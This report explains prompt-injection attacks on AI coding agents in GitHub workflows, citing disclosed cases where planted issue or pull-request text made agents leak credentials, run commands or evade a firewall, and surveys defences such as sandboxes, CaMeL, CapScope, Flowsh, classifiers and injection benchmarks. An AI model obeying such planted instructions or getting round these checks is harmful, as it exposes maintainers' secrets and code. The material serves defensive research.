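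The remaining demonstrations mostly concerned automated workflows. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* described how the security company Aikido tested the workflow that sorted issues for Google's Gemini CLI. The workflow copied each issue into the prompt and gave the agent keys for Google's services and an access token that could change issues and pull requests. Text planted in an issue led the agent to write credentials into the public issue. Aikido used a private copy of the project and test credentials, and Google fixed the flaw within four days of the report.

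Aikido also counted at least five Fortune 500 companies with affected workflows, though it withheld some of the evidence while it worked with them. CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you* reported that Claude Code and Codex by default required the person triggering the workflow to have write permission in the project. Projects could turn that requirement off, and Daelman wrote that when they did so for Claude Code, an attacker able to trigger the workflow could "almost always" obtain a privileged token. Someone evidently still tried this kind of attack on Gemini CLI after Google's fix, since the planted issue that Nakibly and Babo found on its project page in July 2026 was also written to obtain the workflow's token.

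In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan and two Johns Hopkins University researchers published Comment and Control, an attack that worked on three vendors' agents. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes how it worked on each. A pull request's title made Anthropic's security review agent run commands and reveal credentials in its findings. Issue comments made Google's agent reveal an API key. A hidden comment in an issue made Copilot search for secrets and evade GitHub's firewall, although a person first had to assign the issue to Copilot. All three agents could run commands in the environment that held the credentials.

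The vendors confirmed the findings and paid bounties of $100 (Anthropic), $1,337 (Google) and $500 (GitHub), but their remedies were narrow. Google added warnings to the agent's instructions and left its tools unchanged. Anthropic removed one tool. Guan believed the attack would still work in principle with different text, though he didn't attempt a full bypass. GitHub classified the problem as a known architectural limitation. In Guan's view, the planted text is "not a bug; it is context that the agent is designed to process".

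The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* adds that Anthropic received the report in October 2025 and rated the flaw critical. The company updated its documentation but issued no public advisory, so projects that already used the tool could easily have missed the warning.

In a more serious case, RyotaK (2026) reported in *Poisoning Claude Code* that the default write-permission check in Claude Code workflows accepted any GitHub App, a type of automated account, regardless of its permissions. Anyone can create such an app and use it to file an issue on a public project. By default, the workflow could read and change code, issues, pull requests and workflow files. An outsider could therefore get an agent to reveal credentials and then use them to change the project's code. Anthropic's repository for the Claude Code workflow was vulnerable,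 so malicious code placed there could have spread to every project that relied on it.

Anthropic fixed the check within four days of RyotaK's report in January 2026. RyotaK then found that Anthropic's official example workflow let anyone trigger the agent, a setting that many projects had copied. In February, attackers exploited a similar misconfiguration at Cline, another coding tool. Anthropic worked on further fixes until April, rated the flaws 7.8 out of 10 for severity and paid RyotaK $4,800 in total. RyotaK, who works for GMO Flatt Security, says he has reported around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system.

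At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Novee showed that a single untrusted issue could compromise workflows running in their default configurations in Anthropic, Google and OpenAI repositories. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports the outcome for each company. Claude Code ran the attacker's code and exposed GitHub and Anthropic credentials. Anthropic issued several patches and a public vulnerability number. Gemini CLI's limits on commands failed, which exposed credentials and could have led to tampered releases. Google gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and changed which material the agent trusts when it runs unattended. In OpenAI's workflow, an agent could write to AGENTS.md, so planted instructions could carry over from one stage to the next. OpenAI separated the stages and documented the file as untrusted input.

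Novee traced these failures to hidden trust assumptions in the harnesses, and RyotaK's first finding was an error in ordinary permission-checking code. In both cases the software around the model failed, which complicates the advice to assume that the model will fail and rely on that software.

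## How agents are built to limit the damage

Engineers can inspect, test and repair the software around a model, though they sometimes get it wrong. Designers who plan for injection therefore put the limits in that software, where the model's output cannot change them. They first have to decide which powers one agent may hold at the same time.

### Which powers to combine

Willison's lethal trifecta, from June 2025, is a rule about data theft. An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent can see private data, also reads material from untrusted sources, and has some channel for sending data out, so removing any one of these stops the theft. An agent with no outgoing channel, for example, may read private data but can't send it to the attacker.

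The outgoing channel is easy to overlook because a tool can provide one by calling an outside service, loading an image or merely showing the user a link. When researchers demonstrated data theft through such channels in commercial products, the vendors usually closed them. But a developer who connects MCP servers from several suppliers may assemble the trifecta from tools that are harmless separately, and no single vendor can fix that combination.

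In October 2025, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* extended the idea from theft to other kinds of damage. It recommends that an agent have no more than two of three properties within a session, which begins with a fresh context.

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text | Exposure to untrusted content | A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs |
| Sensitive access | Access to private data | B: the agent can have access to sensitive systems or private data |
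| Effects | Ability to communicate externally in a way that could steal data | C: the agent can change state or communicate externally |

If a task needs all three without a new session, the agent should not work autonomously. At a minimum, a person or another reliable check must validate its actions. Meta intends the rule to apply until research makes it possible to detect and refuse injections reliably.

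The important difference is in property C. An agent that deletes a repository or merges a backdoor does serious harm without sending any data out, so the trifecta doesn't describe it. Willison, in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), welcomed the addition of "changing state" for this reason. He soon updated the piece to object that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state as "safe", when that combination can do harm even without private data.

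In the hypothetical calendar library, the triage agent read public issues and held no private data, yet a stranger's hidden comment made it close a real security report. The Rule of Two covers this case only if a public issue tracker counts as a sensitive system. Meta later changed the diagram's wording, and its post describes the rule as a supplement to ordinary principles such as least privilege.

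The condition "within a session" gives designers some flexibility. In Meta's example, an agent browses the internet without access to internal systems, then permanently gives up outside communication before it gets that access, so it can't send out anything private it reads. Starting a new session also removes a stranger's text from the context, unless the agent has saved it in its notes or in an instruction file.

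Meta also describes a coding agent that writes and runs code across a company's internal infrastructure. The agent needs B and C, so Meta restricts A by filtering what it reads according to who wrote it. An agent that handles public issues has to read text from outsiders, so its designers have to limit what it can access and change.

### Tokens, secrets and sandboxes

Least privilege starts with the access token. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, an agent with a token for only the public repository could not have accessed the private ones, whatever instructions the planted issue contained.

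A token with narrow permissions is still worth stealing, because a thief can use it later from another machine. Designers can prevent the theft by keeping the token in a separate program that makes requests on the agent's behalf, so that the agent can't read it. A misled agent may still misuse that program during its run, so the program has to restrict which requests it will make.

A sandbox limits what an agent's commands can do. Its file rules list the folders a command may read or write, and its network rules list the addresses the command may contact. These restrictions also apply to any program the command starts, which makes them harder to evade than a rule that inspects the command's wording. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) notes that even a command with simple syntax can have effects that are hard to predict.

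A fixed list can only allow or block a site. Fetching a page from a public site is usually harmless, but the request can also carry confidential text in its URL. Kim and colleagues conclude that such a list will be either insecure or too restrictive for many tasks, because the risk of a request depends on the data the agent has already read.

Some designs also discard the environment after use. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, can run its tool calls in a separate container for each session, according to Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta*. Deleting the container removes any program or file that a misled agent left in it, but doesn't undo messages already sent or changes already made on GitHub. OpenClaw's documentation calls the container "not a perfect security boundary", and users have to turn it on.

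The sandbox in OpenAI's Codex covers shell commands. A call to an MCP server goes to another program with its own credentials, so even a strict shell sandbox doesn't stop an agent from approving a pull request through that server.

Claude Code combines fixed permission rules with other checks. In its auto mode, a second model checks the agent's actions. Willison reports in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that Anthropic has made this mode the default for its Pro, Max and Team plans. It spares users many approval prompts, and they accept roughly 93 per cent of such prompts, according to Anthropic figures that Kim and colleagues cite. But the second model relies on judgement rather than an enforced boundary, and an attacker may be able to mislead it too.

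### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub's system for running agents in automated workflows combines most of these measures. It runs on GitHub Actions, the platform's existing service for automated workflows. All the components of an Actions job normally share one zone of trust, so an agent could read tokens from settings visible to every process on the machine. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will misuse the channels it legitimately has.

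A maintainer describes the workflow in a Markdown file, and a compiler turns it into a job with fixed permissions. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the compiler's strict mode rejects write permissions for the agent and network rules that admit a range of domains through a wildcard.

The agent runs in a container without any secrets. Three trusted containers stand between it and the outside:

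- A firewall lets traffic through only to the domains on a list.
- A proxy holds the credential for the model provider and passes on the agent's requests to the model.
- A gateway holds the credentials for MCP servers, including the GitHub token, and starts each server in its own container.

GitHub warns that the proxy doesn't check which program inside the agent's container is calling it. Malicious code in the container could use the project's model account during the run, though it couldn't steal the key.

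Keeping files out of reach was harder, because a coding agent needs compilers and other installed programs. Copying them all into the container would have duplicated existing set-up work and required opening the firewall to more addresses. GitHub instead lets the agent run them through a largely read-only view of the host machine's files, and hides selected paths by laying empty folders over them.

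The system handles changes to the repository through what GitHub calls safe outputs. The agent never makes such a change itself. A run goes through these stages:

1. An initial job checks whether the person who triggered the workflow has the required role. Another job cleans the issue's text, for example by turning the marks around an HTML comment into ordinary brackets. The words of the comment still reach the model.
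2. The agent works with read-only access to GitHub. If it wants to post a comment or open a pull request, it writes the proposal to a file.
3. Software searches the run's files for the exact values of known secrets and masks any it finds.
4. A separate detection job gives the proposals, and the original prompt, to another model. This model looks for leaked secrets and malicious code and returns a pass or a fail. It cannot write to the repository.
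5. If the proposals pass, further jobs apply them. The workflow's author has listed which kinds of change are allowed and how many, such as no more than three pull requests in a run. Filters can also remove links and other unwanted content. Each job's token carries only the permissions that its kind of change requires, such as write access to issues for posting a comment.

The detection job is the least certain of these checks, because its model reads material that an attacker may have influenced. An injection that fools both models still can't raise the limit from three pull requests to four, or add a kind of change that the author left out, because those limits are in ordinary code.

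Still, a fully misled agent can propose anything the limits permit. If the author allows pull requests, the agent can propose three with subtle flaws. If it can read private repositories and comment on public issues, it can put private text in a comment. The masking step would miss that text because it searches for credentials, not confidential plans or salaries. Such a workflow still has all three of Meta's properties, even though the agent is read-only.

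The design also depends on its trusted parts, so a flaw in the firewall, the gateway or the operating system could undo the guarantees that rely on them. GitHub says that custom steps and integrations need their own security review. The rules for safe outputs are still changing, and GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) was a working draft on 1 October.

### A triage agent that can only choose a label

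The limits are much stronger when the task needs only a small answer. Suppose the maintainers of the calendar library rebuild their triage agent to sort new issues under four labels: bug, feature request, documentation and question.

1. Someone opens an issue. The workflow takes the issue's number from GitHub's notification and stores it where the model can't change it.
2. A job without any of the project's secrets gives the issue's title and body to the model. The model has no shell or other tools, and no memory of earlier issues.
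3. The model returns a short piece of text as its proposed label.
4. A checker, which is a few lines of ordinary code, compares this text with the four labels. If it matches one exactly, the checker accepts it. Otherwise the checker discards the text and leaves the issue for a person.
5. A separate job adds the accepted label to the issue with the stored number. It has a token for this repository only.

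Even if the injection lets the attacker dictate the model's answer word for word, the checker discards a request to close the old security report because that request is not on the list. The job holds no secret to reveal. At worst, the issue that the attacker filed gets the wrong one of the four labels or no label.

Repeated attempts no longer help the attacker much either. Even if every injection succeeds, an attacker who files a thousand issues gets only a thousand mislabelled issues. That would be a nuisance and cost the project money, but anyone can flood a public tracker without prompt injection.

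The result depends on a few details outside the model. In GitHub's system, the jobs that create issues, post comments and add labels all use the same permission, write access to issues, so the token in step 5 could do more than add labels. Only the fixed code in that job prevents it. The maintainers also have to leave out any label that triggers other automation. For instance, GitHub lets trusted reviewers use approval labels to show agents an outsider's item that they would otherwise not see. If the triage agent could add such a label, a wrong label would give the item an approval that no reviewer had made.

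This agent is also less useful than the original because it can't find duplicates, ask the reporter for missing details or suggest a fix. Those tasks can't be answered with one word from a list, and a simple checker can't distinguish a good longer answer from one an attacker wrote.

### Separating the plan from the data

For more complex tasks, some designs keep outsiders' text away from the model that decides what to do. Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in April 2023. A privileged model reads the user's request and chooses the tool calls without ever seeing untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a summary of meeting notes sent to a colleague. The privileged model decides to find the notes, have the quarantined model summarise them, and send the result.

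The privileged model refers to the summary by name, as a programmer refers to a variable, and doesn't read it either. Ordinary software inserts the text when it sends the message. An instruction planted in the notes can make the summary false, but it can't give the privileged model a new task.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a paper by Luca Beurer-Kellner and thirteen co-authors from organisations including IBM, ETH Zurich, Google and Microsoft, describes a set of such designs. According to Willison's (2025) review, the designs share the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The researchers accept that the agent will then be unable to solve arbitrary tasks. In one pattern, the agent makes a plan before it reads anything untrusted and may then take only the actions in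 that plan.

These patterns protect the choice of actions, but *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that an attacker may still manipulate the data that goes into a correctly chosen tool call. For example, if the plan is to send the notes to whichever address they mention, the attacker only has to change the address.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which addresses both problems. Willison welcomed the Google DeepMind paper in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), after seeing "alarmingly little progress" for two and a half years. With the meeting notes, CaMeL would work as follows.

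1. The privileged model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to the colleague.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the notes as a value that the privileged model can't see.
3. When the program needs the summary, the interpreter passes the notes to the quarantined model and stores its answer as another value.
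4. The interpreter keeps a record for each value of where it came from and who may read it. The summary inherits the restrictions on the notes.
5. Before the message goes out, a policy function examines the tool call, its contents and these records, and returns "allow" or "deny". If the colleague isn't entitled to read the notes, the interpreter doesn't send the summary.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call the resulting guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches the interpreter follows, but can't add a new one. If the program deletes notes marked as obsolete, an attacker who can edit the notes can still trigger the deletion. The protection therefore depends on how the plan is written, and the policies have to block any harmful actions the plan allows.

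Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as email, travel bookings and bank payments while reading planted instructions. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that no attack out of 629 succeeded against CaMeL's released code, but that CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for SecureClaw. In *Twin Agent* (2026), Hu, Jacob and colleagues also found no successful attacks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, CaMeL completed 30.9 per cent of tasks, while an undefended agent completed 61.9 per cent but obeyed 41.5 per cent of the attacks. They allowed CaMeL three attempts at writing a valid program instead of the usual ten, and put the original figure at about 35 per cent.

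The security results for CaMeL agree, and its design explains them. Its usefulness is less certain, because both comparisons come from papers proposing rival designs and Gemini 2.5 Flash is now an old model. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested an extension of CaMeL with five models and found that the loss of usefulness tended to shrink as models became more capable. This is plausible because the privileged model has to write a complete program without seeing the data.

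The extension deals with another problem that arises when agents delegate work. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent asked one agent to read a database of job applicants and another to send a summary to a colleague. Each agent used CaMeL. The coordinator put the summary into its written request to the messaging agent, whose privileged model treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent therefore trusted an instruction planted in the database and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

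Their remedy is to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so that the receiving agent still treats the data as untrusted. On their multi-agent benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent used it separately, and never with the extension. The small difference between the last two results suggests that the weakness seldom mattered in that benchmark, but an attacker who knew about it could look for systems where it did. Tenet's attack through Sentry's own AI system relied on the same kind of relabelling.

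### Why coding strains these designs

A user who asks an agent to fix a failing test usually can't describe the whole task in advance, as they could if they wanted to send meeting notes. The right change depends on the error message, which may point to a file that nobody had thought of. The agent reads that file, tries a change, reruns the test and perhaps discovers that its first idea was wrong.

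Hu and colleagues write an ordinary agent's choice of action as π(T, U, I), where T is the trusted text, U the untrusted text and I the history of the run so far. A planner that works in advance sees only the trusted text, so its choice is π(T, ∅, ∅). If the facts that determine the right plan are in U, it has to guess. Letting the agent plan again after each discovery would allow untrusted text to influence the new plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) likewise describes building the two-model split into an agent's architecture as a rigid choice.

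Hu and colleagues took 232 debugging tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, and planted instructions in the issues telling the agent to create or delete a file. An undefended agent using GPT-5.2 solved 61.2 per cent of the tasks and carried out the planted instruction in 97 per cent. The researchers then split the agent in two and blocked all communication from the half that read the issue to the half that could edit the code. No attack succeeded, but the agent solved none of the tasks. This is an extreme version of the dual-model pattern, since the half that had to fix the bug received no information about it. The result shows that some information from the issue has to reach that half.

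In the Twin Agent design, the model that reads the issue can send the other model short hints, limited to 100 characters in this test. The limit is based on the view that attacks on recent models tend to need long texts, whereas a useful hint can be brief. A detector also screens the hints. Twin Agent solved 62.5 per cent of the tasks and resisted all the standard attacks, at about twice the cost. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence succeeded in 11 of the 232 tasks, or 4.7 per cent.

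Twin Agent therefore makes attacks harder but doesn't give CaMeL's guarantee, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. It also protected only against instructions in the issue's text. The model allowed to make edits could read the repository's files and command output directly, and an attacker could plant instructions in either.

### Limits for agents that have to read the code

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, which lets the model read everything but restricts what each agent can do afterwards. It is designed for systems in which a coordinating coding agent delegates to others. Before any agent opens a file, a model uses the user's request and the project's file names to predict which permissions the task will need. The harness checks this prediction and sets it as an upper limit. Each agent then receives only the permissions within that limit that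 its subtask requires.

In the CapScope example, one agent runs the tests and another edits the source code. The test output contains an attacker's instruction to add a new signing key to an ordinary source file. A policy covering the whole task would have to permit this edit, because fixing the bug also requires changes to source files. Under CapScope, the agent that reads the test output has no write permission, so the harness blocks the edit even if the model tries to follow the instruction.

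Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python repairs, with planted text in five places, using the model Qwen3.5-Flash. The harmful action occurred in 47 of 75 runs without restrictions and in 46 with a conventional list of forbidden commands and files. The list barely helped because the planted requests looked like normal development work. Permissions tailored to the task but shared by all the agents reduced the count to 33, and CapScope reduced it to 3. Agents completed 68 repairs with CapScope, compared with 72 without restrictions.

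Under CapScope, the model proposed the harmful action in 34 of 75 runs, so most of the protection came from the permission check rather than the model's caution. All three remaining failures came through AGENTS.md. Bouras and colleagues attribute such failures to overly broad permissions or to planted text that influenced which permissions the coordinator granted.

CapScope also has gaps by design. An agent allowed to run the tests will execute whatever code they contain, so it still needs a sandbox. An agent allowed to read one file and write to another can copy confidential text from the first to the second.

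Flowsh, a command shell by Kim and colleagues, tracks such movements of data by attaching labels to everything an agent reads. One label records whether the source is trusted, and another lists who may read the data. For each command, Flowsh combines the labels of the agent's context, the command's arguments, every file the command opens and every network address it contacts, keeping the strictest restrictions. Trusted data mixed with untrusted data counts as untrusted. If A, B and C may read one file and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a result that draws on both.

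With the settings that Kim and colleagues propose, Flowsh allows a network request if the agent has read only trusted material or if the recipient may read everything the agent has seen. If an agent has read a stranger's issue and then a confidential design document, a request to the stranger's server meets neither condition, so Flowsh blocks it and the agent can ask the user for permission. If the agent had not opened the confidential document, the same request could go ahead because it would contain nothing secret, whereas a fixed list of addresses would treat both requests the same way.

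Flowsh checks network requests before sending them because they can't be undone. It holds file changes in a temporary layer until the command finishes, then applies or discards them together. Its labels stay with the files, so a note marked untrusted remains untrusted in the next session.

Kim and colleagues ran 19 attack cases in which the attacker completely controlled the model's output after an injection, and none succeeded. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Flowsh needed 22.5 times fewer approvals per completed task than a permissive sandbox that required approval for every action it couldn't guarantee to be safe. Flowsh's task completion rate was also 9.7 percentage points lower.

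Flowsh's labels are still coarse for work on public repositories, because all data from one network address gets the same label. A maintainer's comment and a stranger's comment fetched from GitHub are therefore either both trusted or both untrusted. The proposed settings also let an agent that has read untrusted text change ordinary files in the project folder, since it could hardly fix a reported bug otherwise. It can't change protected files, such as the scripts that run automatically when a developer commits code. A misled agent can still write a flaw into the code it was asked to repair, and a reviewer has to find it before the project accepts the change.

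## The case for training models to refuse injected instructions

A restricted agent can still do harm within its permissions, as when the calendar library's triage agent closed a genuine security report. Permission rules limit which actions an agent can take, but they rarely test whether a particular action is justified. A model that recognised the planted request and ignored it would have prevented the harm while keeping all its permissions.

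Training also helps projects that fail to restrict their agents properly. Each project has to set its own permissions, and Wiz found that many had set them badly, but a laboratory only has to train a model once to benefit every project that uses it.

Training also keeps the agent useful. A trained model can read the issue, follow the steps that reproduce the crash, open whatever file the error message points to and change its plan. Defences that restrict what the agent can do can make it less capable. CaMeL's designers report that it solved 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and Hu and colleagues measured a larger loss. The strictest split between reading and editing left an agent unable to fix any bugs.

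Imperfect training is still useful because the software that enforces restrictions also fails, as Novee and RyotaK showed. A model that resists most attacks leaves fewer for that software to stop.

### Telling the model which text to distrust

The easiest measure is to warn the model in the operator's prompt that text from issues or tools is information, not instructions. The warning changes only the model's input, which also contains the attacker's text, and the model may follow either. Such warnings failed with GPT-3 in 2022 and again in Tenet's tests in 2026.

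Spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers published in 2024, alters outside text so that the model can recognise its origin more easily. The simplest version puts a marker at each end of the text and tells the model not to obey anything between them. An attacker who knows the closing marker can write it into an issue, so that the instructions after it seem to come from outside the marked text. A stronger version replaces every space in the text with an unusual character, which marks it throughout. The most thorough version encodes the whole text and relies on the model to decode it.

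In Microsoft's experiments, spotlighting cut the attack success rate from more than 50 per cent to below 2 per cent. The models tested are now obsolete, and the results are mainly of historical interest. The technique is still used as one of several defences, as in the Azure DevOps server. Its stronger versions alter the text, which is awkward for coding because an agent needs a file's exact text to edit it. In Python, for example, the spaces at the start of a line affect what the program does.

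### Training the model to ignore planted instructions

Markers work better if the model has been trained to recognise them. StruQ, a 2024 method from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, is modelled on parameterised database queries. The application supplies its prompt and the data separately, and software joins them with reserved separators. The software deletes any copy of a separator from the data so that an attacker can't forge one. The researchers train the model on examples in which the data contains an extra instruction and the correct answer follows only the prompt.

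Ordinary code enforces the deletion exactly, but the model learns to follow the separators through training, which does not guarantee that it always will. StruQ therefore only approximates the protection a database gets from parsing.

SecAlign, which followed later in 2024, shows the model a bad answer alongside the good one. For an input x whose data contains an injection, y₊ is an answer to the real request and y₋ an answer that follows the injection. Training reduces the quantity

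−log σ( β [ log( π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ) − log( π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ) ] ).

Here π is the probability that the model gives an answer, π₀ is that probability before this training, σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The quantity falls as training increases the model's preference for the good answer over the bad one. StruQ's examples only reward the good answer, whereas SecAlign also penalises the specific mistake.

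Both methods began with small open models and tasks that fully separated instructions from data. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, also from 2024, dealt with conversations in which several parties give instructions. It ranks the operator's system message above the user's messages, and both above text from tools. OpenAI trains the model to follow instructions from different levels when they are compatible, and to answer as if the lower-ranked instruction were absent when they conflict.

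For simplicity, the first version treated every instruction in a tool's output as one to ignore. Under OpenAI's later Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave, such text has no authority by default, but a higher-ranked party can delegate some to it. Coding agents need that exception because a user who asks an agent to get a project running wants it to follow the README's setup steps. The model therefore has to judge whether each step serves the request. The four roles in Codex are part of the same approach, and Ye and colleagues' experiment suggests that this approach is hard to train.

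Reinforcement learning largely replaced these fixed sets of examples at the leading laboratories. The model practises on simulated tasks with instructions planted in some of the material, and it earns a reward for finishing the task without following them. At OpenAI, the automated attacker built for the Atlas browser supplies the hostile text. When it finds an injection that works, OpenAI trains the agent against it, and the attacker looks for another.

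The model therefore trains on attacks that currently work against it rather than on older ones. It still learns only from attacks the simulated attacker finds. The reward must also credit ordinary work, since a model that ignored every instruction in a repository would be safe but of little use.

### Screening inputs and actions

AI labs add classifiers around the trained model as a further layer of defense. An input classifier checks what the agent reads for planted instructions. An action classifier checks the agent's proposed actions, and may catch an attack with unfamiliar wording if the attack leads to a suspicious command.

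Claude Code's auto mode uses both. Anthropic's name for its input classifiers is prompt injection probes. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, they inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. When the model proposes an action, Anthropic's developer documentation gives this order of checks:

1. The harness applies the user's own rules. A matching rule can forbid the action or allow it at once, though auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code.
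2. Reading files and editing ordinary files in the project folder can go ahead without further checks.
3. Other actions go to the action classifier, which is a second model. It receives the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's own explanations.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent learns why and may try another way. After repeated blocks, the harness goes back to asking the user.

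Because the classifier doesn't receive tool results, text in an issue the agent has fetched can't influence it directly, but it also can't check whether the issue justified the action. Text planted in CLAUDE.md does reach it. Ordinary edits skip the classifier, so only the probes and the model's own training can stop a flaw from being written into the project's source code.

Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat the two layers independently. This argument is most convincing when the planted text looks like an injection and the resulting action looks dangerous, and less convincing when both look routine, as with the malicious package that worried Willison.

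The published evidence for the full combination comes mainly from web browsing. The July card reports a test of Opus 5 against attacks written by professional testers in 129 simulated environments, with ten attempts in each. The attacks succeeded in 3.70 per cent of attempts without safeguards and in none with auto mode. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports a similar test with 110 environments, in which the rate fell from 2.64 per cent to zero. The testers developed the second set of attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not revise them to get past auto mode.

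Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, claimed more broadly that training, probes and auto mode together bring the success rate of injections in Claude Code to "~0", as quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*. The outside tester's 720 failed attempts in August are consistent with that claim. But the coding tests in the two cards use only the probes, not the action classifier, and those tests have since become much harder.

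### Results on the Gray Swan benchmark

The most widely quoted figures come from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several model developers. Participants in public competitions wrote injections against leading models, and the benchmark reuses the ones that worked on many of those models. The attacks are fixed, so they aren't adapted to the model under test.

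In the July card, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0 per cent chance of success against Opus 5 and a 5.5 per cent chance against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. With a single attempt, the chances were 0.2 and 0.5 per cent. Anthropic had switched off its additional safeguards, so the improvement was in the model itself. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an older Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt and 33.6 per cent of the time within ten. The two benchmarks use different attacks, so the change between them can't be measured exactly.

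The best model from another company in July was Muse Spark, at 16.5 per cent within 15 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20.0 per cent. Anthropic notes that other companies' models may have had extra safeguards running. The Sol figures also show that repeated attempts are far from independent. A single attempt succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time, which would give about 38 per cent over 15 independent attempts, nearly twice the measured rate. Attacks evidently succeeded early in some scenarios and kept failing in others.

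By September, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. On the larger set, the attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0 to 4.8 per cent, although the underlying model was the same. Fable 5.1 did better, at 0.1 per cent for one attempt and 1.0 per cent within 15. In the coding scenarios, its rate within 15 attempts was 0.3 per cent. Anthropic left the injection probes off but kept its misuse classifiers on, as it now requires for outside tests.

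### Results against a trained attacker

Anthropic warns in both cards that testing against a fixed set of attacks can give false reassurance. Its coding tests therefore use Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains to improve its injections. Shade gets 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan trained the first version on those scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the new models, so it had adapted to the tasks but not to the model under test. Gray Swan trained a stronger version on the same scenarios for longer and with more varied attacks.

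Each cell below gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success. All the models could reason before acting.

| Card and model | Version of Shade | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| July: Opus 4.8 | First | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 2.09%; 15 of 40 |
| July: Mythos 5 | First | 0.45%; 8 of 40 | 0.41%; 11 of 40 |
| July: Opus 5 | First | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
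| September: Opus 5 | First | 2.68%; 27 of 40 | 0.39%; 11 of 40 |
| September: Fable 5 | First | 9.70%; 31 of 40 | 2.42%; 20 of 40 |
| September: Fable 5.1 | First | 9.26%; 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| September: Sonnet 5 | Stronger | 19.47%; 36 of 40 | 15.76%; 35 of 40 |
| September: Opus 5 | Stronger | 90.93%; 40 of 40 | 18.21%; 40 of 40 |
| September: Fable 5 | Stronger | 86.87%; 40 of 40 | 34.09%; 39 of 40 |
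| September: Fable 5.1 | Stronger | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |

A commonly cited comparison, 0.41 per cent for the Fable 5 generation against 2.09 per cent for Opus 4.8, was measured with probes on. Without probes, the figures are 0.45 and 7.03 per cent, so training accounted for most of the difference.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, yet Mythos 5 scored 0.45 per cent in July and Fable 5 scored 9.70 per cent in September against the same version of Shade. The scores differ because Fable has a classifier meant to stop malicious users from misusing it for cybersecurity tasks. When the classifier blocks a request, the product can pass it to the older Opus 4.8, which is easier to mislead with malicious text. The September tests included this fallback for the first time, and Opus 4.8 supplied 99 per cent of the valid responses for Fable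 5 and 95 per cent for Fable 5.1.

Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests directly in the test with the first version of Shade and 2,826 in the test with the stronger one, and no attack on those requests succeeded. This is the best evidence in either card for what training can achieve. However, the misuse classifier determined which requests Fable 5.1 answered, and it presumably diverted those that looked most like cyberattacks, so the remaining attacks may have been easier to resist.

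The higher figures better describe what users face, because users get the whole product, including the fallback. That may be changing. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked 55 per cent fewer requests in early tests. If fewer coding requests now go to an older model, the newer model's training will protect more of them.

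The fallback doesn't explain all the high rates, because the stronger Shade also succeeded against Opus 5 and Fable 5 directly, at least once in each of the 40 scenarios for both. In July, fewer than one attempt in a hundred had worked on Opus 5. Opus 4.6 had also done well in February, when it resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment without safeguards, according to VentureBeat. From a low rate in one of these tests alone, readers can't tell whether the model is robust or the attacker isn't yet good enough.

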